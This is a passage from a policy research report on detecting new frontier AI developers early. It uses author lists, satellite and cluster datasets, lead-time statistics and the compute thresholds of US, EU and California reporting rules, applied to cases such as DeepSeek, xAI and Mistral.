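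The career histories would have helped even less. They would have shown a team from good Chinese universities with few links to the leading American laboratories, but other Chinese developers hired people with similar backgrounds. Zegart and Johnston compare DeepSeek's authors only with the team behind OpenAI's o1. To tell whether DeepSeek looked unusual in early 2024, an analyst would have needed the same figures for its Chinese competitors, including those that never built a strong model.

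Author lists become more useful when combined with information about computers. Zegart and Johnston treat the five papers they studied as all of DeepSeek's open research, but there were others, including the paper on Fire-Flyer II that An and colleagues published in August 2024. Twelve of the 31 people who contributed to all five language-model papers also co-wrote that one. Anyone who compared the names could have seen that people building DeepSeek's models were also running a cluster of 10,000 chips. This would have been good confirmation of a connection that Yu had already reported fifteen months earlier, after asking Liang.

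Author lists can also be out of date when they appear. The R1 paper lists Luo Fuli as an author, although TechNode reported that she had moved to Xiaomi a month before its release.

The method would probably work better if an analyst instead started with researchers credited on the best existing models and watched for several of them to reappear under an unfamiliar company's name. This would have identified Anthropic and Mistral, but later than news of their founders' departures did. It would have missed DeepSeek, because most of its recruits had not worked on a leading model before.

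### Epoch AI's list of clusters

Epoch AI maintains two datasets on computing. The older one, *GPU clusters*, supplied the data for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Its compilers ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "A100 cluster", with each search covering twelve days of the period from 2019 to 2025. A language model extracted possible clusters from more than 20,000 web pages, which left about 2,500 candidates for people to check. Two Chinese-speaking analysts searched for systems in China. The dataset includes only clusters that, when they started running, had at least 1% of the computing speed of the fastest cluster then known.

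As of March 2025, the dataset covered an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity. It included between 20% and 37% of all H100s, but less than 4% of Google's own chips and less than 1.5% of the H800s and A800s that Nvidia made for China. DeepSeek would therefore have been hard to track with this dataset once it moved from A100s to H800s.

They also tried to match the 25 largest known training runs to clusters in the dataset, and found a confirmed or plausible machine for about half. They made a separate list for Chinese models. The results for developers covered in earlier sections were mixed:

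| Model | Matching cluster |
|---|---|
| Grok-2 | Probably one that xAI rented from Oracle |
| Grok-3 | Colossus in Memphis |
| Mistral Large | Probably Leonardo, the public supercomputer in Italy |
| Mistral Large 2 | None |
| Inflection-2 | One known only from reports of the training run |
| Inflection-2.5 | None confirmed |
| Claude 3 Opus, 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet | None |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Yes, but not named |

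The match between Inflection-2 and its cluster would not have given any warning, because the compilers learned of the cluster from reports about the model's training. The most striking gap is Anthropic, which had been at the frontier for at least a year by March 2025. The compilers could not link any of its three largest models to a machine.

DeepSeek's cluster has no name because Epoch AI hides the names of all Chinese systems. It also rounds their specifications to one significant figure and keeps its method of finding them private. Earlier reports by American researchers had cited Chinese websites that later lost the relevant information or began to carry malware, and Epoch AI wants to protect the sources that remain. The precaution is reasonable, but it withholds from the public the owner's name, which anyone looking for a new developer needs most. Epoch AI may give trusted researchers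 the full data on request.

### Epoch AI's list of sites

The newer dataset covers data centres and depends much more on satellite images and permits. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described 13 sites, all in the United States. By the end of 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 96, mostly American, with a combined capacity of 15.1 gigawatts. These sites account for an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity.

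A search for a data centre often starts with a news report. Epoch AI learned from The New York Times about Amazon data centres in Mississippi, which other reports placed in Madison County. Researchers scanned satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings there because they resembled an Amazon data centre in Indiana. Researchers also find some sites by accident while looking for others.

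Once the researchers have located a site, they estimate its power from its cooling equipment, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. They count the cooling units, measure the fans and compare them with the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. At a Google data centre in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two large fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity listed in a permit document. They then infer the type of chip from the owner's recent purchases, and divide the site's power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server, to estimate the number of chips.

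Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, its researchers mistook air-cooled units for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

This dataset includes Chinese sites by name. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* covers a campus in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment. It works out when each building opened from parked cars and the coloured streaks that spinning fans leave in satellite images, along with a local government notice about the completion of one building. Satellites can therefore provide some of the information that Chinese owners no longer disclose, at least for a campus this large.

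The main weakness of Epoch AI's site data for early warning is that Epoch learns of most sites from announcements, news, social media or existing databases, so someone has usually noticed them already. Epoch focuses on the largest sites and acknowledges missing many below 100 megawatts. A new developer's first site is likely to be one of these.

### How small a site outsiders can find

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how detection gets harder as sites shrink. They are interested in treaties that would limit AI development, and in whether inspectors could find chips that a country had not declared. They assume that each H100-equivalent needs about one kilowatt. The table summarises their estimates for sites that nobody is trying to hide, with the power of the largest extended from the same ratio:

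| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Prospects of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Large cooling towers or chillers | Good |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly good |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Much worse |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Almost none from images |

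A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because it needs a lot of cooling for its size. It fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 has cooling equipment that looks like a supermarket's, and a site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

The methods also need different kinds of access. Anyone can use satellites without the target country's permission, but aircraft and drones need access to its airspace. Electricity records require the utility's cooperation, and even then a steady load of 10 megawatts could belong to a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill. Seismic and acoustic sensors have to be near the site, so they are only useful for checking a site that is already suspected. Intercepting network traffic reveals little, because the chips in a training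 cluster communicate almost entirely inside the building. Building permits, sales records and whistleblowers can help detect sites of any size, though small sites have fewer employees and leave fewer documents.

The boundary at 10,000 H100-equivalents is uncertain. It comes mainly from one test, in which an automated classifier for satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think a determined owner might hide even 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

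They also count chips. Using Epoch AI's data, they estimate that the world has 20.2 million AI chips, of which 15.7 million (78%) have a known corporate owner. Chinese owners hold another 1.12 million, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or to owners the data don't identify. When they wrote, Epoch AI had located only about 15% of all chips, so outsiders knew who owned a chip far more often than where it was.

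Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. This limit is very loose, because a cluster of a million H100s would be nearly as powerful as Colossus 2, the most powerful data centre Epoch AI knows of.

### High-Flyer and xAI on the same scale

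High-Flyer's Fire-Flyer II had 10,000 A100s, each with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. The H100's peak is 989 trillion, so the conversion is:

10,000 × 312 ÷ 989 ≈ 3,200 H100-equivalents

xAI's Memphis site reached 100,000 H100-equivalents on 2 September 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, three weeks after it had reached 25,000.

| | Fire-Flyer II | Colossus 1, September 2024 |
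|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | about 3,200 | about 100,000 |
| Power for computing equipment | about 3.1 megawatts | about 139 megawatts |
| Place on Koopmanschap and Barten's scale | between 1,000 and 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Prospects of detection by satellite | poor | good |

The figure for High-Flyer, about 3.1 megawatts, comes from An and colleagues, who measured 2,500 watts for each of about 1,250 servers. It leaves out storage, network equipment and cooling, and probably reflects typical rather than maximum use. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates peak demand by multiplying the chips' rated power by 2.03 to account for other equipment and, for 2021, by 1.18 to account for cooling. With cards rated at 250 watts, that gives about 6 megawatts. By both estimates, Fire-Flyer II was below the 10 megawatts at which satellite detection becomes reliable. One of the four data centres that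 the classifier missed had a capacity of 3.2 megawatts, almost the same as the measured figure for High-Flyer.

Colossus was easy to see by comparison, but an analyst still had to know where to look. Epoch AI later dated the start of construction to 24 April 2024, six weeks before the public announcement, when a new road appeared beside the old factory. The road would hardly have attracted attention at the time. Electricity records would have been misleading because xAI ran much of the site on its own gas turbines.

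Fire-Flyer II looks small in this comparison only because clusters grew so quickly. Its combined peak speed was about 3.1 × 10^18 operations a second, close to the 3.5 × 10^18 or so of Summit, the US government machine that was the world's fastest at the start of 2019. Fire-Flyer II was an important computer in 2021, but satellites could easily have missed the building that housed it.

DeepSeek later trained V3 with even less computing power, using H800s equivalent to about 2,000 H100s that needed perhaps 2 or 3 megawatts. This supports Koopmanschap and Barten's main worry, that detection will fail as developers learn to build strong models with less computing power. An inspector who could find every site above 10,000 H100-equivalents might still have missed the cluster that trained V3.

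### Rented and scattered chips

All these estimates describe buildings and owners, so they identify a developer only if it uses its own chips. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the chips at Colossus 1, but Anthropic has used all of them since about June 2026. Mistral rented its chips in 2023, so both a map of sites and a tally of chip owners would have attributed them to its cloud supplier.

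Spreading chips over several sites makes each site harder to find. A developer could match Colossus's first 100,000 H100s with 32 sites the size of Fire-Flyer II, each below 10 megawatts. Connections would be slower and the engineering more complicated, but Google DeepMind and OpenAI have already trained large models across more than one campus. Epoch AI's list of clusters does not show which sites developers used together.

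*Trends in AI Supercomputers* counts a cluster only if its chips are on one continuous campus. Its compilers left out about 30,000 H20s that they thought DeepSeek probably owned, because they could not tell whether the chips were in the same place. The chips would total about 4,500 H100-equivalents, more than Fire-Flyer II.

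## Lead times from first public signal to first competitive model

Even a complete list of clusters and research teams would help a government only if it had time to act before a strong model came out. The lead time depends on which public signal it is measured from and which release it is measured to, and for DeepSeek the choice changes it by years. The table gives the months between four public signals and three DeepSeek releases.

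| Signal | DeepSeek LLM, November 2023 | V2, May 2024 | R1, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchase: news report on Fire-Flyer II, 29 January 2021 | 34 | 39 | 48 |
| Announcement: High-Flyer's plan to build large models, April 2023 | 8 | 13 | 21 |
| Filing: registration of the company, 17 July 2023 | 4 | 10 | 18 |
| Paper: report on DeepSeek LLM, January 2024 | −1 | 4 | 12 |

The figure is negative because the paper came out after the model it described. The chip purchase has the longest lead times but is the least specific signal. The paper made clear what DeepSeek was doing, but it came out only four months before V2.

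xAI's signals follow a similar pattern. The first press report about Musk's plans came almost two years before Grok 3, while the Memphis announcement came eight months before it. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of xAI* dates the start of Grok 3's training to 23 July 2024, less than seven months before the release.

### A rule for "competitive"

To compare companies by a single rule, this section defines a developer's first competitive model as the first whose score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is within five points of the best model released by that date. The index is convenient because it combines many benchmarks into one scale and covers models from 2023 onwards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

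Artificial Analysis' index is less suitable for comparisons over time because the firm has changed its scale. Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 30 when it came out in October 2026, but about 17.7 after the next revision, according to FutureSearch.

The table applies the five-point rule to Epoch AI's scores. The gaps are calculated from the unrounded scores.

| Model | Release | Score | Best earlier score | Gap | Competitive |
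|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 119.5 | 126.2 | 6.7 | No |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 121.0 | 126.2 | 5.2 | No |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 126.5 | 126.2 | none | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 124.6 | 127.6 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 127.5 | 130.0 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Grok-2 (December version) | December 2024 | 130.8 | 136.6 | 5.9 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | 142.7 | 9.6 | No |
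| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 142.7 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 139.1 | 142.7 | 3.6 | Yes |
| Inkling | July 2026 | 148.7 | 162.5 | 13.8 | No |

By this rule, DeepSeek became competitive when it released V2, eight months before R1 made it famous. V3 was a better model but did not qualify, because OpenAI had released the full version of o1, which reasons before it answers, nine days earlier. V3 was only about two points behind the best model without that ability. The result for V2 agrees with Patel and Nishball, who wrote the day after its release that it was nearly as good as GPT-4. These scores were not available then, since they come from data that Epoch AI collected up to September 2026.

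Several results are too close to the threshold to rely on heavily. Mistral Large missed it by a fifth of a point, and Epoch AI's 90% range for V2, 119 to 127, spans it. The table dates Grok 3 to February 2025, when xAI showed it to the public. Epoch AI lists it under April, by which time Google had released a stronger model and the gap had grown to 5.6 points. With the April date, xAI's first competitive model would be Grok 4, in July. The index also has no score for the August 2024 version of Grok-2. If that version was as good as the December one, it would have beaten every earlier model on the index, and xAI would have been competitive six months sooner.

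Epoch AI's list does not include the first Claude or any model from Inflection or Reflection. Inflection published scores close to GPT-4's, but its model can't count as competitive without independent tests. Reflection's Beam scored far below the top five on Artificial Analysis' index. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports that Reflection's own results also put Beam behind the top Chinese models on a widely used test of command-line tasks.

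### Eight developers on one timeline

The figures in brackets are months since founding, and a plus sign marks a censored case. For companies still trying to build a competitive model, the count runs to 5 December 2026.

| Developer | Founding | Earliest public signal | First general-purpose model | First competitive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2021 | Departures from OpenAI, 29 December 2020 | Claude, March 2023 (26) | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 (38) |
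| Inflection | March 2022 | SEC filing, May 2022 | Pi, May 2023 (14) | None before its team left in March 2024 (24+) |
| xAI | 9 March 2023 | Press report, 27 February 2023 | Grok, November 2023 (8) | Grok 3, 17 February 2025 (23) |
| Mistral | 28 April 2023 | Funding round, 13 June 2023 | Mistral 7B, 27 September 2023 (5) | Mistral Large 2, 24 July 2024 (15) |
| DeepSeek | 17 July 2023 | Report on Fire-Flyer II, 29 January 2021 | DeepSeek LLM, 29 November 2023 (4) | DeepSeek-V2, 6 May 2024 (10) |
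| Reflection AI | March 2024 | Public launch, March 2025 | Beam, 5 October 2026 (31) | None (33+) |
| Safe Superintelligence | 19 June 2024 | Founders' announcement, 19 June 2024 | None (29+) | None (29+) |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | Public launch, February 2025 | Inkling, 15 July 2026 (17) | None (22+) |

The table counts only general-purpose models, so it leaves out DeepSeek Coder, a specialised tool for programmers that DeepSeek released on 2 November 2023, almost four weeks before DeepSeek LLM. It also leaves out the live-conversation model that Thinking Machines previewed on 11 May 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Thinking Machines drops a new, highly responsive model designed for humanlike interactions*, 2026). Counting that model would shorten the company's lead time from 17 months to 15. Reflection's lead time is 31 months whether it ends on 5 October, when the company opened Beam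 to early users (Capelouto and Gold, *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs*, 2026), or eleven days later, when it published the weights. Anthropic is the most debatable case. It described a working assistant in a paper in December 2021, but readers could not use it, so the table counts Claude as the first model. Counting the earlier assistant would cut the lead time from 26 months to 11.

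Abu Dhabi's TII had no founding date for its AI work, but it announced its language-model programme on 23 December 2021. Noor followed four months after the announcement and Falcon 40B seventeen months after it. TII has never had a competitive model by this rule. Falcon 180B was 14.5 points behind GPT-4, and Epoch AI scores it slightly below Llama 2 70B, though their ranges overlap. Meituan and Xiaomi were existing companies when they started building models, and both are missing from the index. According to FutureSearch, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro led Artificial Analysis' ranking of open models in October 2026 with 46 points, eight points short of the overall top five.

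### The wait for a first model

Seven of the eight companies took an average of 15 months to go from their first public signal to their first competitive model. The eighth, Safe Superintelligence, has already gone 29 months without one, so the average for all eight must be at least 16.75 months.

The Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends, avoids having to guess how long the company will take. It follows the share of companies still waiting. Each time a company releases its first model, the analyst multiplies that share by the fraction of the remaining companies that did not release one:

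share still waiting = previous share × (1 − releases ÷ companies waiting just before)

A censored company counts among those waiting until its known time runs out, then drops out without lowering the share.

| Months since founding | Event | Companies waiting just before | Share still waiting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | DeepSeek releases its model | 8 | 7/8 = 87.5% |
| 5 | Mistral releases its model | 7 | 87.5% × 6/7 = 75% |
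| 8 | xAI releases its model | 6 | 75% × 5/6 = 62.5% |
| 14 | Inflection releases its model | 5 | 62.5% × 4/5 = 50% |
| 17 | Thinking Machines releases its model | 4 | 50% × 3/4 = 37.5% |
| 26 | Anthropic releases its model | 3 | 37.5% × 2/3 = 25% |
| 29 | Safe Superintelligence's known time ends | 2 | 25% |
| 31 | Reflection releases its model | 1 | 25% × 0/1 = 0% |

The median lead time is 14 months, the first point at which the share falls to half or less. The share stays at exactly half until month 17, so some statisticians would report a figure between 14 and 17 months.

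The share of companies without a model falls to zero in the last line of the table because Reflection, the only company left in the calculation at 31 months, released Beam at that point. This doesn't mean that every company releases a model within 31 months. If Safe Superintelligence still has no model on 19 January 2027, its wait will also have reached 31 months. The calculation will then include two companies at the 31-month mark, and the final share will be 12.5% instead of zero.

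The method also assumes that a censored company is as likely to release a competitive model as others that have waited as long. This is doubtful for Safe Superintelligence, which set out to avoid interim products.

### The wait for a competitive model

Only four of the eight companies have had a competitive model, so most of the calculation depends on incomplete waits. DeepSeek's release at 10 months lowers the share still waiting to 87.5%, and Mistral's at 15 months lowers it to 75%. Thinking Machines leaves the calculation at 22 months without a competitive model. Five companies therefore remain when xAI releases one at 23 months, and the share falls to 75% × 4/5, or 60%. Inflection, Safe Superintelligence and Reflection then leave without one, so Anthropic is the only company remaining when its release at 38 months lowers the share from 60% to zero.

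The median is therefore 38 months, but that is just Anthropic's lead time. The other companies' lead times show only that the median is longer than 23 months, and even that depends on how "competitive" is defined.

Inflection had given up trying to build the best models, so counting it as waiting indefinitely is more realistic than dropping it at 24 months as if it might have succeeded later. The share still waiting would then fall from 60% to 30% when Anthropic succeeds, and the median would remain 38 months.

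The next table shows how the two medians respond to other choices.

| Choice | Median months to first model | Median months to first competitive model |
|---|---|---|
| All eight, from founding | 14 | 38 |
| DeepSeek from the January 2021 report on its cluster, others from founding | 17 | 38 |
| All eight, from their earliest public signals | 17 | 38 |
| Only the four that became competitive, from founding | 6.5 | 19 |
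| Inflection-2.5 accepted as competitive | 14 | 24 |
| A gap of up to seven points allowed | 14 | 30 |

Counting from DeepSeek's chip cluster raises its lead time to a first model from 4 months to 34, but raises the overall median by only three months. Because a single extreme value has little effect on a median, the median can hide the disagreement that matters most for early warning, which is whether a large chip purchase by a hedge fund should count as a signal at all.

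Counting only the successes has a much larger effect, cutting both medians by half or more, because it removes the companies that are taking longest. A government that studied only DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Anthropic would expect a typical new developer to take about a year and a half to produce a competitive model. Reflection and Safe Superintelligence have each taken well over two years without producing one that outsiders could recognise.

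The 38-month figure is no more reliable. Accepting Inflection's own unverified test scores would lower it to 24. The permitted gap also matters. With a gap of seven points, Claude 2, Mistral Large and the December version of Grok-2 all qualify. With three, DeepSeek first qualifies with R1 and xAI with Grok 4, but the median is still Anthropic's 38 months.

### Longer waits since 2024

The two oldest companies, Anthropic and Inflection, had lead times of 26 and 14 months. The three founded in 2023 took 4, 5 and 8 months. Of the three founded in 2024 and 2025, Thinking Machines took 17 months, Reflection took 31, and Safe Superintelligence has not yet released a model. Lead times therefore seem to have shortened around 2023 and lengthened afterwards.

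Part of the recent increase in lead times comes from companies doing something else first. Thinking Machines sold a tool for adapting other developers' models, and Reflection spent its first year on coding software. Reflection publicly committed to training at frontier scale in October 2025 and showed Beam 12 months later. Measuring Reflection's lead time from that announcement lowers the median for all eight companies to 12 months as well.

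First models have also become much larger. Mistral 7B had 7.3 billion parameters, whereas Beam has 501 billion and Inkling 975 billion. A small model was enough to attract attention in 2023, when few good open models were available, but a newcomer in 2026 had to compete with many large ones. Despite the longer wait, Inkling was about as far behind the best model at its release as Mistral 7B had been, at 13.8 points on Epoch AI's scale compared with 14.4.

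Those gaps represent different amounts of time because the leaders are now improving faster. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by 6 points a year among models that do not reason at length, and has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At the newer pace, Inkling was about a year behind. A five-point gap equaled ten months of progress at the old pace but equals just over four months now, so a fixed gap is now a stricter test of whether a model is competitive.

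Entrants in 2023 also had an advantage because the top score on the index barely changed. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led for roughly a year, and no later model has led for much more than three months. By the summer of 2026, even established companies found the five-point rule hard to meet. Of the models in Epoch AI's data released in July and the first half of August, only some from Anthropic and OpenAI met it. Google's best release in that period, Gemini 3.7 Flash, missed by about a third of a point, although Flash models are not Google's largest.

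A time-based rule, such as the one-year lag that *Frontier AI Auditing* allows, would treat newcomers more evenly. Inkling narrowly passes that test, with a score of 148.7 against 147.5 for the best model available a year earlier. If Thinking Machines counted as competitive at 17 months and the other dates stayed the same, the median wait for a competitive model would fall from 38 months to 23. But the index isn't reliable enough to apply this rule fairly to the companies founded in 2023, because their early models would have to be compared with models from 2022, and Epoch AI warns that its estimates for that period are highly uncertain.

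FutureSearch forecasts much longer waits for the newer companies. Its median dates for a frontier model fall 82 months after founding for Safe Superintelligence, 83 for Thinking Machines and 91 for Reflection. These figures are not directly comparable with the 10 to 38 months that the four successful companies took, because FutureSearch uses a stricter definition. The forecasters also expect the leading companies to speed up their research with AI, which would make them harder to catch. If they are wrong about this, the waits could be much shorter.

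It is therefore fairly clear that first models have taken longer to appear since 2024, at least when timed from founding. It is less certain that developers now take longer to become competitive. All three companies founded in 2023 had a competitive model within 23 months, whereas Reflection and Safe Superintelligence have gone longer than that without a recognised success. Thinking Machines is close to 23 months and has continued to release models, but none has come near the top. Its Inkling 2 Small scores about 31 on Artificial Analysis' revised index, compared with 46.5 for the best open model, according to FutureSearch.

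### The limits of eight cases

Even if these eight companies were a random sample, they would leave the typical wait very uncertain. Each company would have an even chance of being faster or slower than the true median. The chance that at most one of the eight is faster would be 9 in 256, and the chance that at most one is slower would be the same. We could therefore be about 93% confident that the true median wait for a first model is between the second-shortest wait in the sample, 5 months, and the second-longest, about 30 months.

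The apparent trend is also weak evidence. If the six companies founded since 2023 had released their models in a random order, the three newer ones would have had a one in twenty chance of coming last. The groups were chosen after the dates were known, however, which weakens that result. The companies are not independent either, because several have founders from OpenAI, most depend on Nvidia's chips, and all compete with the same leading developers. One change in the industry can therefore delay several of them at once.

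The larger problem is that these companies were included because they became famous, raised a great deal of money or had well-known founders, so they are not a random sample. Adding Adept, Character.AI and Aleph Alpha, and counting them and Inflection as never producing a competitive model, leaves 57% of the companies without one after Anthropic produces its first at 38 months. The median lead time is then undefined, because fewer than half of the companies ever produce a competitive model.

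A full list of entrants would probably change these findings further, because it would include companies that bought chips, hired researchers and closed before anyone wrote about them, as well as companies too new to have released anything. The eight cases show that a company can go from registration to a competitive model in ten months, but a government can't use them to estimate how likely the next company on its list is to do the same.

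## Which new developers reporting rules would have caught

A government can order new developers to report themselves instead of searching for them. The main attempts since 2023 are a US executive order, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. Most of the models in the earlier sections came out before these rules applied, but comparing them with the thresholds suggests that the rules would have been poor at identifying new developers. DeepSeek-V3 was below every threshold, and the companies that would have had to report were already in the news.

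### What each rule requires

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) covered companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" broadly capable models that could threaten national security. These companies had to tell the government about current and planned training, who held the model's weights, how they protected the weights, and how the model performed in safety tests. Until the Commerce Department set other conditions, this requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who acquired, built or owned a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second also had to report its location and computing power.

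In January 2024 Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models, so it could only ask companies it already knew about. Its proposed rule of September 2024, in the Federal Register (2024), would have required American companies to come forward every quarter with any plans for a training run or cluster above the thresholds in the next six months. Commerce would have kept the reports confidential. The rule was still a proposal that November, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked the order behind it on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1.

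The United States has not replaced this duty. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that, under a June 2026 order, companies may voluntarily let the government examine certain models for 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The government uses classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks to decide which ones to include. The same document mentions a bill, H.R. 6356, that would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act that deals with transparency and security testing. Testing can't start until there is a model, so it would usually come months later than notice of a planned training run.

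The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official text of the rule, gives developers two weeks to notify the Commission once they reach the threshold or know that they will. Because developers have to reserve chips in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total number of operations before a large run begins. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies outside the EU must comply if they put the model on the EU market, which includes offering it for download.

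The EU duty has applied since 2 August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand documents, test models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

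California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, would rarely reveal a new developer, though it may make established ones more open. It uses the same 10^26 threshold as the revoked order but does not require notice of training. A developer has to publish a report on a new frontier model only by the time it releases the model. Some of the stricter duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which few newcomers have.

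### The thresholds applied to past models

DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. R1's extra training added little. High-Flyer's Fire-Flyer II reached 3% of the American threshold for clusters.

The table assumes each rule was in force at the time and applied to every company. The figures for Grok-1, Grok-2, Mistral Large and Claude 3 Opus are Epoch AI's estimates. The figure for Grok 3 assumes ninety days of training on 100,000 H100s at 40% of their peak speed. Cluster speeds are for 16-bit arithmetic.

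| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Over 10^25 (EU) | Over 10^26 (US order, California) | Cluster speed as a share of 10^20 | Would notice have come before the press had the story? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | 2.9 × 10^24 | No | No | 3% to 10% | No notice due |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No | 2% | No notice due |
| Falcon 180B | 3.8 × 10^24 | No | No | 1% | No notice due |
| LongCat-2.0 | 8.6 × 10^24 | No | No | Unknown | No notice due |
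| Inflection-2 | about 10^25 | Too close to call | No | 5% | No, press reports from 2022 |
| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 | Probably | No | 2% (planned cluster) | No, press reports from June 2023 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | Probably | No | Unknown | No, press reports from May 2021 |
| Grok-2 | 3.0 × 10^25 | Probably | No | Unknown | No, press reports from February 2023 |
| Grok 3 | about 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | 99% | Not for xAI, but possibly for its cluster |

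Several of these results could easily change. Inflection gave only a round figure for Inflection-2, whereas the Commission asks for two significant figures. Mistral planned to rent 1,536 H100s, which would have performed only about 9 × 10^24 operations between September 2023 and the release of Mistral Large. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, Mistral must have used more computing power than it planned. The figure for LongCat-2.0 covers only pre-training, but the EU also counts post-training, which would have taken the model over the threshold if it added another 16%.

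Grok 3 is the only model here trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its cluster is the strongest example in favor of the American approach. In 16-bit arithmetic, 100,000 H100s have a combined peak of 9.9 × 10^19 operations a second, just short of the threshold of 10^20. But the proposed rule referred to a theoretical maximum for integer or floating-point operations. H100s are twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so about 50,500 of them would have reached the threshold.

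The proposed rule would have required companies to report by the 15th of January, April, July and October. xAI had been negotiating with Memphis officials for months before the public announcement on 5 June 2024, so it would probably have had to include the cluster in an April report. The government would then have known about the cluster seven weeks before the public. If xAI had settled its plans only after 15 April, its report would have been due in July, almost six weeks after the announcement.

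The proposed rule might have been more useful for Safe Superintelligence, an American company that publishes almost nothing about its work. The company would have had to report a planned training run above 10^26 operations even if it never meant to release the model. Outsiders don't know whether it has ever planned one. It would not have to notify the EU until it intended to put a model on the European market.

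### Which companies the rules could reach

The US government could not have made DeepSeek report under its proposed rule, however low the threshold. The rule covered American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under American law, and people located in the United States. DeepSeek is a Chinese company and trained V3 on its own chips. The rule would not have covered Meituan or Xiaomi for the same reason.

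Biden's order also told Commerce to propose a separate rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers' large training runs. This rule suited TII and Mistral much better, because TII trained Falcon 180B on Amazon's servers and Mistral rented some of its chips from CoreWeave, another American company. But the order set the threshold for these reports at 10^26 operations too, about 26 times what Falcon 180B used. A lower threshold could have revealed both developers.

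The EU's rule could apply to DeepSeek if the company offered its models in Europe. DeepSeek's reported chip-hours work out at about 57 days of training, so V3's run must have begun by the end of October 2024. If the threshold had been 3 × 10^24, just below V3's total, notice at the start of the run would have reached Brussels roughly two months before the release. By then, seventeen months had passed since Yu reported DeepSeek's plans, and specialists had been writing about V2 since May.

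The Commission also could not have counted on getting that notice, because DeepSeek could have said that it had not yet decided to offer V3 in Europe. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. That power would have helped it regulate V3 after its release, but not learn about it beforehand.

### Lower thresholds

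The argument for lowering the threshold is that the present ones miss some of the new developers governments most want to know about. In October 2024, Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned the Commerce Department that compute thresholds might miss high-performing models (Omaar 2024, *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*). DeepSeek released V3 two months later. Omaar was arguing against the rule, but the same point can support a lower threshold.

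The next table shows how much smaller the regulated projects would become. It assumes H100s running at 40% of their peak speed and rented at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

| Threshold (FLOP) | H100s needed for ninety days | Rental cost | Past models it would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | about 33,000 | $105 million to $210 million | Grok 3 |
| 10^25 | about 3,300 | $11 million to $21 million | Mistral Large, Claude 3 Opus, Grok-2, possibly Inflection-2 |
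| 10^24 | about 330 | $1.1 million to $2.1 million | DeepSeek-V2 and V3, Falcon 180B, Grok-1, LongCat-2.0 |
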